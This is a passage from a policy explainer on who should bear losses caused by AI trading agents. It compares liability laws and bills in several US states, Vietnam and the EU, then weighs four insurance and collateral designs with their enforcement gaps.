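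The amount that operators are required to cover can be far smaller than the worst-case loss. American law required offshore oil operators to show that they could pay up to $150 million. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, more than 400 times as much. BP was rich enough to pay, but a small operator with the minimum cover would have gone bankrupt and left most of the cost to others.

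### Who would be liable?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. All five trading platforms that Finder reviewed make customers bear their own investment losses, so compulsory liability insurance might pay those customers nothing. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). But there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user is responsible for an agent's conduct, and both influence what it does.

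Recent laws and proposals answer the question in very different ways:

| Measure | Who would be liable | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607, in committee in November 2026 | Chatbot providers | Injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care |
| Federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 | Developers and deployers | Product liability |
| Future of Life Institute's model law, July 2026 | Frontier developers only | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault |
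| Illinois SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 | Frontier developers | Intentional or reckless critical harm, if the developer publishes safety documents |
| Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Damage, even if the deployer followed the rules |

A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as consumer products, according to Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). The bill might cover a chatbot that makes purchases, but a court would have to decide whether losing $100 counts as an injury. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would let people bring federal cases against developers and deployers over defective AI products.

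The model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would not help with ordinary trades. It exempts deployers and users, and its key provisions do not include a duty to insure. It would void contracts that make smaller firms cover a frontier developer's liability. Under the full text, an AI model cannot own property or enter contracts. An agent could still operate the software that posts a deposit or buys a policy, but the deposit and the policy would belong to a person or a firm.

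An Illinois bill would instead remove much of AI developers' reason to buy insurance against critical harms. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for such harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) did not list it among the enacted state laws on AI developers and deployers. Some other state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

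Vietnam has gone furthest in giving deployers a reason to insure. If a high-risk system causes damage even though it was properly managed, the deployer must compensate the victim and can recover the money from the developer only if their contract allows it. Conventus Law expects this rule to lead companies to rely on contracts and insurance. The rule would apply to trades between agents only if Vietnam classed the trading agent as high-risk.

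Bills in Missouri and Ohio deal more directly with companies that cannot pay. Under Missouri Senate's *SB 859*, courts could make a parent company or controlling party pay for significant harm if it had deliberately given an AI subsidiary too little money to cover damages. The Ohio bill contains a similar rule. These rules would discourage operators from using companies with few assets to avoid liability, but they apply only after the harm, and the victim has to prove that the underfunding was deliberate. They also would not help if the operator itself had too little money to cover the damages.

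In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left this requirement out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability and withdrew the proposal in 2025. AI operators generally face no such mandate, but California makes companies that test or deploy self-driving cars show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The state can enforce this because the companies need its permission to put the cars on the road.

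Lawmakers could require insurance without first settling who is liable. The policy would pay the user whenever a listed loss occurs, as the Agentic Risk Standard does by contract. Afroze's pools would work similarly. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken its rules. This would also avoid some of the delay of a lawsuit. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani and two colleagues from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, points out that most cases end in a settlement between lawyers, after which nobody has to investigate what went wrong.

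### Four designs

| Design | Who would enforce it | Which agents would slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cover | Users, by asking for proof | Agents whose users do not ask |
| Collateral required by a platform | The platform's software | Agents that trade elsewhere |
| Compulsory liability insurance for operators | A regulator, perhaps with help from payment companies | Agents with foreign, anonymous or very small operators |
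| State cover above a cap | The government, through insurers | Agents with no ordinary insurance |

Voluntary cover suits large businesses. More than 90% of business leaders in a survey that Trout and colleagues cite want insurance tailored to frontier AI, so many will buy it without a law. A small operator will buy it only if customers insist. The GPT-4o buyers that Lei and colleagues studied bought everything offered, whether or not collateral was available, so users' agents may not insist on insurance unless someone tells them to. Trout and colleagues suggest lighter rules for this market, such as mandatory reports of severe AI incidents and a deadline for insurers to end silent cover. Both would make prices more accurate without making insurance compulsory.

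A collateral rule set by a platform is the easiest kind of requirement to enforce, because the software can refuse a job until the deposit arrives. It also works across borders and does not require a court to find the operator. The deposit would have to depend on the job's value, because a flat $100 would be about 300 times the average x402 payment but too little to protect a $10,000 trade. A platform earns money from sellers, so it may set deposits low to attract them. Two agents can also avoid the rule by paying each other directly. The platform could let an established operator show proof of insurance instead of paying a deposit, which would help honest firms that are short of cash.

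**Compulsory liability insurance** would cover an operator wherever its agents traded. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know who runs each agent, which many operators do not declare. Payment companies could help by refusing transfers from agents without proof of cover, although an agent that holds its own digital tokens may not need a payment company. The law would also need to exempt small operators, since a $1,000 annual premium would use up the fees from 500 jobs at $2 each. Some operators would then split their business among several companies to stay below the limit, so the regulator would have to treat companies with the same owner as one.

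Countries with compulsory car insurance often run a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. A similar fund for uninsured agents would be easy to cheat. A user could create an anonymous agent, pay it $100, let it vanish and claim $100 from the fund. To prevent this, the fund would have to cover only trades with agents whose operators were known, which would exclude victims of anonymous agents, who need the fund most.

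**State cover above a cap** would help pay for disasters but not for small losses, such as $100. A possible model is the American terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 2001. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, though businesses can decline it, and after a large attack the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. For AI, the government could agree to share losses only if insurers checked their customers' agents.

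Such a programme would face political resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not act as a "liability shield" for AI laboratories, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). The government could still make the laboratories bear the cost by paying victims first and then collecting the money from every frontier developer, including those whose models had not failed. This would spread the cost across the industry, as reactor owners' contributions do.
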